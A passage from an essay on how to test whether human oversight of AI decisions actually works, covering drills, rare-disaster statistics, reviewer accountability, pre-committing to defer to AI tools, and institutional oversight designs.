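A drill at an announced time doesn't test the difficult task of noticing that something is wrong. In 2018, the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian. She could have performed well in a drill the day before. Simulated faults at unexpected times would be a better test, and Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later. But running them on the live system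 interrupts real work, and the stop function may behave differently in a separate copy. If every drill goes smoothly, overseers may also become too confident that they could stop a real failure.

### Grave harm, rare disasters and accountability

If there is good reason to believe that reviewing cancer scans saves lives, it would be wrong to leave some unreviewed just to measure the effect. If nobody knows whether review saves lives, the case is closer to a clinical trial, in which some patients go without a treatment because its benefit is uncertain. Even then, an organisation should first try old scans and planted errors, which are safer sources of evidence.

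Randomly omitting review is dangerous, and it is useless for measuring whether review prevents rare disasters. If a disaster occurs once in 100,000 tasks without review, and review halves the risk, showing this would take about 4.7 million tasks with review and as many without. Overseers and their employers therefore have to rely on simulated disasters, and can't be sure that a real one would look the same. A long period without a disaster is weak evidence that the overseer prevented any, because there would probably have been few or none without her.

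Another objection is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who is refused a benefit may want a person to explain the decision, hear her complaint and take responsibility, even if review does not reduce errors. This is a good reason to keep some reviews that do not improve results.

But the reviewer's influence still matters. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. A reviewer with a few seconds per case may lack at least one of these. The EDPS warns against scapegoating overseers for failures caused by the system's design or the organisation. An organisation that measures what its reviewers can catch can better decide what to hold them responsible for.

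### Committing in advance to defer

If people usually make an AI system's decisions worse, perhaps they should stop intervening. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore an AI system's advice when it would help them most. He recommends that decision-makers who recognise this weakness commit in advance to defer to the AI. If they don't, he argues, third parties may make the commitment for them.

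This would help the doctor in the earlier example. When there are two possible diagnoses and the errors are equally serious, overriding the tool improves accuracy only if she is right in more than half of their disagreements. She was right in fewer than a third. She might still do better than the tool in some kinds of cases, and reports on her overrides would show which ones, so she could commit to deferring to the tool in the rest.

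*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a milder position, in which people would accept an AI system's recommendations by default where it has proved reliable, and a human would handle conflicting evidence and cases outside the system's competence. Himmelreich's argument complicates this position, because a person who mistakes difficult cases for easy ones may also be bad at recognising these exceptions.

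Another option is to let the system identify the cases a person should decide. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from it. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set.

A person who permanently committed to deferring to the system would stop trying other responses, so she might not notice if it became less reliable or met new kinds of cases. She could keep learning by recording her own judgments without applying them. A binding commitment would also fit badly with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, under which overseers of high-risk systems must be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation".

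### Oversight by institutions

Other proposals move much of the work from individual reviewers to institutions. Sterz and colleagues describe a call for "institutional oversight" by Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy. Under this approach, organisations would need evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. Usually, an organisation appoints an overseer and assumes that she helps.

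Johann Laux, whose work EDPS summarises, argues for "institutionalised distrust", designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may make mistakes or have bad incentives. Organisations would justify their use of a system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions, and publish the results of tests of human oversight. People affected by a decision could also challenge it in court.

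Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Some people would correct individual outputs in real time, others would look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system, and others would enforce rules and contracts. People in the second layer could detect the difference between 96% and 97% because they can combine thousands of cases from many reviewers.

However, combining cases does not supply the missing comparison. If a company introduces review in every department at once and errors then fall, its managers may credit the reviewers with an improvement that came from a new version of the AI system. They could test whether review reduces errors by introducing it in a few departments at a time, in random order, and comparing these with the departments that do not have it yet.
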